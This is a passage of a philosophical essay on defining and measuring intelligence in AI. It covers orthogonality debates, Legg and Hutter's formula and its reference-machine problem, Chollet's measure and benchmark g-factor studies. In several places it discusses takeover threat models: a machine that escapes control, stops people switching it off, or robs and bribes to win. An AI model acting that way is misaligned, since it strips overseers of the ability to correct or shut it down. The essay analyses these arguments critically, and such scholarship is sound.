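Strawson's complaint that an exact replacement "changes the subject" applies to stipulations as well as to explications. In a 1963 essay, he compared Carnap's method to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood how the human heart works. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes, but that some purposes call for a special tool, such as the microtome, which cuts slices thin enough for a microscope.

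Which of them is right depends on what the questioner wanted to know. Someone who asks whether machines will become more intelligent than people may be worried about losing her job, or about who would win a war. In that case, an answer about prediction and steering answers her question. But she may instead want to know whether a machine could be wise, or understand what it reads. The Americans in Sternberg's survey counted admitting one's mistakes as part of intelligence, and the stipulated definition leaves this out.

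Yudkowsky and Soares openly change the subject by telling readers not to think of "artificial book smarts", consciousness or likeness to humans when they see the words "artificial intelligence". This is reasonable in an argument about danger, because a machine that outmanoeuvres people is dangerous whether or not it is wise. Strawson's objection becomes serious when the conclusion is repeated without the definition. A newspaper reader who reads that machines are now "more intelligent than people" may well conclude that she should trust their judgement.

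### One word, two senses

A writer can also forget his own stipulation. The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that psychologists had ruined words like "learning" by giving them technical meanings. He joked that the people working on "mechanical translation" might still have had government money if they had called it "word-by-word text manipulation". The online essay *danger of suggestive terminology* repeats his warning and applies it to newer terms such as "reasoning" models. It recommends replacing such terms with plain descriptions, at least in private thought, because even useful terms can distort thinking.

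Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a shift of meaning in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They set out the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

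Nick Bostrom, whose work Müller and Cannon draw on, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. But when Bostrom defends the second premise, the *orthogonality thesis*, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the means to a given end, which they call instrumental intelligence. They think each premise is true in its own sense of the word, but if the senses differ, the conclusion doesn't follow.

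They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of intelligence throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, and someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could come to think it a waste of a life. A mind that exceeds ours in every domain, including ethics, should be able to do the same.

Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs that play Go at a superhuman level already have a lot of it, but they threaten nobody, because they never consider anything outside the game. A dangerous version would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think of this could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They argue that anything able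 to escape our control would have to think like a general, who must keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war, rather than like a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge any change by its current goal. A machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips would adopt a new concern for ecosystems only if doing so led to more paperclips, which it usually wouldn't. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changes its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷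 paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström also denies that greater intelligence makes every thought easier to accept. An intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal" is false for the Go machine, and its intelligence will stop it from believing the sentence. Häggström recognises that this reply assumes a good deal about ethics. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals, a superintelligent machine might discover them, but whether they would motivate it is a separate question.

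Müller and Cannon were right to ask for one sense of "intelligence" throughout, and their distinction exposes a premise about how minds revise their goals that the word had obscured. Häggström argues for that premise. But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only that more or less any level of intelligence *could in principle* go with more or less any final goal. People sometimes revise their goals, but that doesn't refute the thesis, since one clever mind that never revised its goals would be enough to confirm it. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, it doesn't imply anything about how likely a bad combination is.

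### Steering by definition

The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. If intelligence includes steering by definition, the reviewer argues, it is a tautology that any sufficiently intelligent system will shape the world. The reviewer holds that understanding and acting are distinct capacities, since an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic.

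Superintelligent machines in the stipulated sense are good at steering by definition, just as raimexes are rational by definition. This tautology does not establish whether anyone will build such a machine or where it would steer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue those points separately, and any of their arguments may fail. By their own outline, Chapter 3 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, Chapter 4 that nobody would have intended those ends, and Chapter 5 that the machines would do better by taking resources that people need.

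The reviewer's complaint has more force against readers who take evidence of prediction as evidence of both abilities. If a system gets much better at predicting text and someone reports that its "intelligence" has grown, readers can easily assume that it has also become better at steering events towards its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two abilities are linked. A physicist who wants better predictions has to design experiments and change her plan when she notices that she needs stronger magnets. They say that even choosing what to think next is steering. The Reason reviewer replies that this only shows that systems that can't act can't make certain predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but it still wouldn't control the weather.

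The reviewer is right on this point. Choosing the next step of a calculation and choosing the next government are both steering in the broad sense, and a system could be excellent at the first without attempting the second. In *What is intelligence?*, Vastola (2025) imagines a book that contains the best advice for every goal and situation. He thinks the book would obviously be intelligent even though it can't do anything, but notes that people also associate intelligence with the ability to act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the book is a superb predictor, but it steers only if somebody reads it and follows its advice.

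The reviewer is less reliable about the technology, describing language models as predicting without steering and claiming that engineers build the planning parts of AI agents by conventional methods. By 2025, developers were also using rewards for success to train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, so such models learn to steer as well as predict.

The review also offers markets as a counterexample. They predict scarcity and steer resources, nobody fully controls them, and they have made people richer. But a market steers largely towards what people will pay for, so its destination comes from human wants. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the example and say it shows how much depends on the free parameter.

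### Definitions that do no work

A stipulated definition can be clear but useless. Someone could define "intelligence" as a person's height multiplied by the number of languages she speaks, and measure it to three decimal places, but the product would predict hardly anything that the two numbers don't predict better separately.

A sceptic might also call the prediction-and-steering definition worthless because it explains nothing. If "intelligent" means "good at getting results", then it is circular to say that a machine got results because it was intelligent. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, an online discussion, one contributor compares "intelligent" with "fast". "The cheetah won because it was fast" rules out a head start and competitors who weren't trying. "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out luck, superior numbers and better technology. Both explanations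 are informative, even though one could go deeper by describing the cheetah's muscles or the general's brain. But they are informative only because there is other evidence of the ability. If Lee had fought a single battle and nobody knew anything else about him, calling him intelligent would merely redescribe the victory.

The stipulated definition also supports at least one general law, as the definition of a heat engine does. A forecaster can't average better than −0.50 on the colour of the sky without learning more about the particular morning. This limit applies to any person, market or machine, including predictors that nobody has built yet. But it applies to one question at a time, and it gives no reason to expect that a system near the limit for the sky will also be near the limit for elections.

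### Barring the word

When two people argue about whether a machine is intelligent, it is often hard to tell whether they disagree about the machine or about the word. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with a story from the American philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people dispute whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once they see this, they have nothing left to argue about.

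Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't depend on finding such neat definitions. The disputants stop using the word and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world; if not, it was probably only about what the word means. For example, once people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet give up the word "planet", they may find that they agree about its orbit, its size and everything else. For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own label, X₁ and X₂, and asking what the two sides still dispute. Müller and Cannon do much the same when they mark the two senses of "intelligence" with subscripts.

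In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recommends a similar exercise, which he names after Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. One man says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and another says that it doesn't. Without the word "sound", the first would say that the tree causes vibrations in the air and the second that it causes no experience of hearing, and they agree about both. Yudkowsky's rule is stricter than Chalmers's, because he advises people not to define the troublesome word at all. He also advises them to avoid its synonyms and any new word with the same role, and to describe only what they would observe and the mechanisms involved.

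He applies the exercise to AI. He guesses that if someone asked a group of futurists whether artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on agreeing. If they had to describe what they expect to see without using words like "computers" or "think", they might find that they expect quite different things.

The test has limits. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who gave it up couldn't state their moral disagreements, but the disagreements might still be real. Chalmers thinks few words are this basic, and "intelligence" is unlikely to be one of them, since so many people have tried to define it in other terms. The choice of word can also have practical consequences. For example, whether people call an act "torture" affects what they do about it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find in *Unsocial Intelligence*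 that definitions of AGI reflect incompatible values, so a dispute over that label may partly be about what companies ought to build.

Take the sentence "Superintelligent machines will escape human control", and bar "superintelligent", "intelligent", "smart" and "capable". Someone who believes the sentence might offer these in its place:

- A single system will predict the results of experiments, battles and negotiations more accurately than the best human specialists.
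- It will make and carry out long plans in unfamiliar settings, and succeed even when organised groups of people oppose it.
- It will pursue some outcome that nobody chose for it, and stop people from switching it off because that would prevent the outcome.

Pinker might grant much of the first claim but deny the second, since he thinks fast thinking doesn't shorten experiments. The Reason reviewer would attack the second and third, arguing that markets and societies resist and that a good predictor needn't pursue anything. Müller and Cannon would ask why a system that satisfied the first two claims would never reconsider its aims. These disagreements all remain when the barred words are removed, so they aren't merely verbal.

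A different critic might accept all three claims but insist that the machine still wouldn't be *truly* intelligent. She and Yudkowsky would then agree about everything the sentence warns of and disagree only about the word "intelligent". Chalmers stresses that two people can disagree verbally over a sentence while another two disagree substantively over the same sentence.

### Predictions and joints

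The first of the three replacement claims shows that the barred word, "intelligence", carried an assumption that different skills occur together. The claim attributes skill at experiments, battles and negotiations to one machine, although these activities have little in common on the surface. Under the definition, someone can call that combination of skills "intelligence", but the definition gives no reason to expect the combination.

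A stipulated definition doesn't have to match a real division in nature to be allowed, but it may have to in order to support predictions. Yudkowsky has argued that it does. In his 2008 essay *Where to Draw the Boundary?*, he wrote that the real challenge is working out which things resemble one another and which have a common cause, not finding a definition for a word. His example is an invented word that covers lightning, compasses and hypnosis (which Franz Mesmer called "animal magnetism") but leaves out light. Anyone may use such a word, but people who tried to discover how the thing works would get nowhere, because what they learned from lightning and compasses wouldn't apply to hypnosis, and they would have excluded light, which belongs with the first two. On this view, a word is useful for prediction only if the things it covers share more than the definition mentions. "Intelligence",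 defined as prediction and steering, would meet this condition if systems that predict and steer well in several fields usually did so in others.

Pragmatists about classification answer that a boundary only has to suit a purpose. Scott Alexander defended this view in his 2014 essay *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories*, in which a time traveller tells King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon has good reason to ignore him. Solomon groups animals by where people catch them, which works better than ancestry for a king organising fishermen and hunters. Brigandt treats money in a similar way. A pragmatist could say that a military planner has good reason to put generals, markets and chess programs in one category, because she wants to know what might outplan her and doesn't care what is inside it.

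But Solomon's category works because its members all live in water, so catching them takes boats and nets. Yudkowsky might call this fact a joint, and Alexander a convenience. If they avoided both words, they would probably agree about whales, though they could still disagree about whether some ways of grouping animals are better than others for nearly every purpose.

Some predictions follow from the stipulated definition and don't depend on correlations between abilities. A program that steers chessboards better than its opponent will probably win, whatever else it can do. If a machine steers events in general better than all of humanity, and towards something people don't want, people will probably not get what they want. The conditional in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is largely a prediction of this type, given the book's premises about goals.

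Predictions about whether anyone is close to building such a machine, by contrast, extrapolate from tasks a system has already done to tasks nobody has yet given it. A pragmatist who makes them needs the abilities to occur together just as much as Yudkowsky does. Deep Blue was better than Kasparov at steering a chess game, but an observer in 1997 could have applied the definition correctly and still been wrong to conclude that IBM would soon have a machine that could run the company.

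## Mathematical definitions and the choices inside them

Ana was a better forecaster than Ben on one list of questions and a worse one on another. We could avoid choosing a list by including every possible question. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried this for actions as well as forecasts. They distilled experts' definitions into the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula covering every environment that a computer could simulate. They hoped this would favour no culture or species. If they succeeded, abilities can be weighted into one quantity without arbitrary choices, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are wrong to say that every scale has an equally plausible rival.

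### Legg and Hutter's formula

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward varies between environments. In one example, the agent can only move up or down, and it earns a reward whenever its move differs from the one before. The available reward halves each turn, so the total never exceeds 1. An agent that remembers its last move can alternate and collect nearly all the reward, while one that chooses each move without regard to the last can expect about half at best.

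The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with one term in the sum for every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that sets the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
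- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, a Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the formula also needs a *reference machine*. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. With any ordinary choice, a string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have a high K because no much shorter program prints them.

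Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, which is also the chance of producing a particular 10-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. The weights have to differ because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but it gives 58 for the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, so weighting these heavily rewards it for using the razor.

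*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

The weights give Deep Blue a very low score, since it earns credit only at chess. If the rules of chess and an opponent took just 1,000 bits to describe, the weight of chess would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one part in 10³⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter are happy with this result, and note that a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would beat Deep Blue. But the same arithmetic also gives tiny weights to medicine, translation and almost anything else people care about. They admit they don't know how high a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and some learning algorithms might do about as well by this measure. In Carnap's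 terms, the formula is far more exact than the ordinary concept but may not be very similar to it.

Nobody can calculate an agent's score either, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, but statisticians can only check for some regularities. If they defined randomness by those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The comparison is a good answer to Boring's view that intelligence is what the tests test, but it doesn't solve the practical problem of calculating a score. Legg and Veness try to approximate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and concede that building a usable test from the definition isn't straightforward.

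### A ranking that reverses

Changing the reference machine can increase K by at most the length of a translator that lets the new machine run programs written for the old one, whatever the environment. But changing K by a fixed number of bits multiplies an environment's weight by a fixed factor, which can be enough to reverse a ranking.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent P earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and agent Q earns 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. On one reference machine, the first environment has a K of 2 and the second a K of 5. On another machine, the two K values are swapped.

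| Reference machine | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | P's total | Q's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Two | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.228 |

P's total on machine one is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.031 × 0.1, or about 0.228, which is more than four times Q's. On machine two Q leads by the same margin, although neither agent has changed. The values of K differ by only three bits here. A 100-bit translator, still a very short program, would allow the weights to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

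Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the choice is limited to simple machines. A third agent that earned 0.95 in both environments would indeed beat P and Q on either machine, because it dominates them.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

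Eight years later Hutter himself helped to show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied a slightly broader version of the measure, in which future rewards count for less than present ones and every score lies between 0 and 1. Several of their results concern AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine but which no computer could run. They proved that:

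- For any agent that a computer could run, there is a reference machine on which its score comes as close as one likes to the highest possible. This includes an agent that does nothing.
- For any AIXI, there is a reference machine on which its score is as close as one likes to 0 while the highest possible score is close to 1.
- On any reference machine, an AIXI designed for some other machine can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible.

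The second result is the easiest to see. Imagine an environment that gives no reward, ever, if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it is any other. Suppose this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the rest is shared among all environments in the original proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so the weighting is as "universal" as the original, but AIXI now scores no more than 0.001. The first result uses a similar environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen routine and gives no reward from the agent's first departure onwards.

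They also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, there is an environment that leads them to the point where their actions first differ, then rewards one forever and the other never. So comparisons like Alexander's between GPT-6 and GPT-2 hold only if someone first excludes perverse environments like this, which a measure that includes every environment can't do.

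The results don't show that scores are arbitrary once the machine is fixed, or that two machines people would actually choose ever give very different scores. Leike and Hutter call their own rigged machines unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural" without relying on the ranking one hoped to get.

They discuss several repairs:

- In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find the natural machines by considering how easily each machine can simulate the others, and looking for a stable set of probabilities over them. It turned out that no such set exists.
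- One could require short translators between any proposed machine and a standard one. But then someone has to choose the standard. The requirement would also need to be very strict. Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which AIXI abandons a pointless routine only if it expects less than a thousandth of the full reward, and a translator of ten bits is enough to run the standard machine's programs on it.
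- Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores more than AIXI does, and whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the machine. This improves the agent and leaves the score as it was. The agent must also try actions that it knows are very likely to be costly or dangerous.

The choice of reference machine matters much less for prediction alone. If a system uses the same kind of weights only to predict a sequence that a computer could generate, changing the reference machine changes the limit on its errors by no more than a constant. A forecaster who wrongly expects a grey sky will still see that it is blue, whereas an agent that wrongly expects disaster from an action never takes it and so never learns that it was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares treat steering as less settled than prediction because the goal is a free parameter. In Leike and Hutter's work, even two agents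 that share the goal of maximizing reward can act differently forever because they started with different assumptions.

### Chollet's choice of scope

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a chosen scope of tasks, rather than every environment, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise it with built-in knowledge or practice. His example was OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, it took only days for non-champions to find reliable ways to win.

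Each task in the scope contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks. *Priors* are the share of the information needed for a solution that the system has before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale. *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution differs from the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. For example, suppose that two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5, the fractions are 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.6/0.6 = 1. The faster learner is twice as intelligent on that task.

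Chollet values simplicity less than Legg and Hutter do. He imagines a program that learns from two labelled points on a line, "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. A third point, at −0.1, is also true. The short rule gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. He concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping information that was useless in the past.

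The evaluator chooses the scope and the values. A task counts only if someone gives it a positive value, and Chollet says that these values are subjective, as is the skill level at which a task counts as solved. His examples show how much the result depends on these choices. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. People will therefore look more intelligent if the scope is full of short routes and two-dimensional puzzles than if it is full of long routes and four-dimensional ones.

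Chollet still considers a human-centred scope necessary. He compares intelligence with physical fitness, much as Alexander compares it with strength. People's scores at sprinting, swimming and sit-ups presumably correlate, but it doesn't follow that a very fit person could cope on Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. He thinks the general factor in mental tests is similar, broad by human standards but narrow compared with the range of all possible problems. Measuring intelligence always requires a scope, and human tasks are the only one researchers can currently explore and assess.

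This argument supports having *some* scope better than it supports choosing the human one, which Chollet defends mainly as practical. He allows that very different intelligences could exist and be valuable. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem has equal weight. Legg and Hutter had already answered that their weights aren't equal, so the theorem doesn't apply to their definition. Chollet argues more convincingly that people wouldn't be interested in a system whose abilities had nothing in common with their own.

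Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition, which is also Carnap's attitude to explication. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with nearly the same title as Chollet's paper, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks apply his definition using abstract puzzles, and Aguilera Briones worries that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

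Chollet's definition also depends on the choice of reference machine. He uses the same notion of shortest programs to measure priors, experience and difficulty, and he assumes a fixed universal machine to run them. Because he divides by the length of the solution, the choice matters less for long solutions. A difference of 50 bits is 5 per cent of a 1,000-bit solution, but half of a 100-bit one.

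### Newer definitions, similar choices

More recent proposals also leave choices to their users. Ng's *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence without using rewards or learning. It counts a system as intelligent with respect to a concept if, given examples of the concept, the system can produce more that judges can't tell from the originals, within a tolerance ε. ChatGPT, for instance, is intelligent with respect to the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli if judges can't tell its pictures in that style from the studio's own. The evaluator chooses the concept, the judges and how to score their verdicts. Ng replies that these choices aren't arbitrary, because people study the concepts that meet their needs, and judges must be able to detect differences smaller than ε.

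That reasonably explains why people pick some concepts over others, but it lets human interests set the scope again, as Chollet does openly. The definition also has a loophole. A photocopier that receives one drawing and returns an exact copy has zero error, whoever the judges are, because they score each picture by itself. Ng accepts that memorising systems can be intelligent, but few people would say the same of photocopiers.

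*A Matter of Time* (2026) adapts Chollet's measure to living things, which have to stay alive while they learn. The first version of the adapted measure multiplies the skill gained by a measure of viability and divides by the sum of the data, energy, development and time required. Users must specify in advance what counts as competence and viability. They must also decide how to weigh joules against hours in that sum, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about weights applies to the denominator too.

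*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) counts only one resource, energy. It divides the useful structure a system gains by the work it dissipates while learning, which gives a figure in bits per joule for a brain or a chip. This measures only learning, so a system that has stopped learning scores zero, which doesn't mean it has zero intelligence. Engineers can measure joules without knowing anyone's goals, but calling structure "useful" raises the question of what it is useful for. Legg and Hutter would object to counting energy at all. They say a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person wouldn't be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

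Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses Carnap's four criteria to compare six definitions, including IQ, reward, learning efficiency and prediction. He prefers prediction but thinks it leaves out what a system does with its predictions, so he defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, and "benefit", like "steering", is incomplete until someone specifies what the system is trying to gain. Chen believes the long debate can now end, but researchers who give more weight to fruitfulness than to similarity may choose differently from the same six.

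### What a formula allows people to prove

The reference machine is at least a definite choice, so two researchers who rank P and Q differently can find out that they used different machines, and a third can test how often the order changes across many machines. People who disagree about whether a mathematician or a diplomat is more intelligent seldom identify the source of their disagreement so exactly. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) says that clear concepts help by making disagreements more precise, even if they don't end them. He regards formulas like Legg and Hutter's as idealisations to study, not as foundations for the field.

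Exactness also made it possible to discover the problem. Legg and Hutter replaced the informal phrase "a wide range of environments", about which nothing could be proved, with a sum. Leike and Hutter could then prove that the sum depends on the choice of machine, that no agent dominates another, and that this choice affects prediction less than action. These results concern goals and environments in general, and they hold even for agents that nobody has built.

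Some inferences from a high score are provable too, but only those about very simple environments. Suppose an agent's total is 0.1 below what it would get by earning the most reward possible in every environment. In an environment with a K of 2, and so a weight of 0.25, its reward can be at most 0.4 below the maximum, because a larger shortfall would lower the total by more than 0.1. With a K of 4, the weight is only 0.0625, so the agent could earn nothing there. The score therefore guarantees nothing about how well the agent does at a task as complicated as chess.

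A forecaster wants to make that kind of inference, from tasks a system has done to a complicated one it hasn't. P earned 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in the other because the example was set up that way, and the formula would also work if P had earned 0.9 in both. Whether real systems that do well in one environment also tend to do well in others depends on how people build and train them, and researchers can only find out by testing them.

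## Scores for AI systems and thresholds for general intelligence

Developers publish their language models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can compare the models' scores as Spearman compared schoolboys' scores. They check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. If they found no such pattern, nothing unified would seem to underlie the models' abilities, and the third step of the folk-concept objection would look right for machines, whatever is true of people.

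Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and this pattern is stronger than in people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as school arithmetic, law and European history. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found much the same with 77 models and eight benchmarks.

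The models in both studies are out of date, but newer work repeats the result. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers more recent general benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers only cybersecurity tasks.

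| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Kearns's, for instance, is a share of the variance that his factors explain together, not of the total variance. But all the percentages are well above the 40 to 50 per cent that *g* usually accounts for in people.

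### How tests and models inflate the factor

The largest percentage in the table comes from the narrowest set of tests, 23 cybersecurity tasks. These have a lot in common, so it isn't surprising that the ten models rank in nearly the same order on all of them. Tests in broader sets can overlap too. Ilić and Gignac combined questions on law, medicine and general facts into three separate tests of knowledge, which correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were in effect one test counted three times. None of their 12 tests involved spatial ability, which human intelligence tests usually include. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the single factor it found partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them measure the same thing.

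Long tests also raise correlations, because random error averages out over more questions. Luck and lapses of attention add random error to a person's score, and random error in one test can't correlate with anything in another. Models don't get tired, so they can take long tests, and the median test in Ilić and Gignac's set had 300 questions. Ilić and Gignac put the typical reliability of their tests at 0.97, where 1 would mean no random error, and that of human tests at 0.75 to 0.80. Dividing a correlation by the reliability of the tests gives a rough estimate of what it would be without the error. The estimate is about 0.61 for people and 0.75 for the models, so random error accounts for nearly half of the uncorrected difference between people and models.

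The choice of models matters even more. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of two parts. The first depends on how much computing power was used to train the model and is the same for every test, while the second is specific to that model and that test. If the first part has a variance of 3 and the second a variance of 1, any two tests correlate at 3/4 = 0.75, and with five tests the main dimension accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.75)/5, or 80 per cent, of the variance in scores. If we keep only models trained with similar amounts of computing power, so that the variance of the first part falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and the main dimension's share to 36 per cent, although no model has changed.

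Real samples mix models of very different sizes and ages. Ruan and colleagues found that within a *family* (models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way), the main dimension rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) suggests that the gains from scale on a large public leaderboard may come mostly from one such dimension. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in models' scores, depending on the benchmark. When he removed this trend, the main dimension's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Kearns removed the effect of model size, measured by the number of adjustable parameters, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

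These corrections shrink the factor, but most of it remains. When scores on two puzzles have a correlation of 0.64, whichever of two random models does better on one puzzle also does better on the other nearly three times in four. When the correlation is 0.48, this happens about two times in three.

### A proxy for size

Kearns concludes that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size and calls it illusory. When he included size in his analysis and rescaled the scores so that they could follow an S-shaped curve, two factors of similar importance replaced the dominant one, with 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But when he used the rescaled scores without size, he got 41 and 37 per cent. So the rescaling seems to have split the factor, and size made little difference.

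Even if the factor does track size, it is not "illusory." If more training on more text improves a model's arithmetic, its grasp of sarcasm and its knowledge of law, training is a common cause of all three. Khalidi requires only causal links between the properties of a kind, and Boyd requires a mechanism that keeps them together. Training could provide either. It is a more definite candidate than anything psychologists have found behind *g*, because developers can vary the amount of training and measure how the abilities change.

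The cause operates only under certain conditions, though. Developers have usually trained language models on a broad mixture of text, so more training has meant more text on every subject. If a developer spends the extra compute only on programming problems, the model may improve at programming but not at law. The studies also cover only language models. Deep Blue or a self-driving car would score close to zero in most columns of the table. The results therefore count against the objection's third step for large models trained on broad text, the type most current forecasts concern, but not for machines in general.

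### Several dimensions, perhaps

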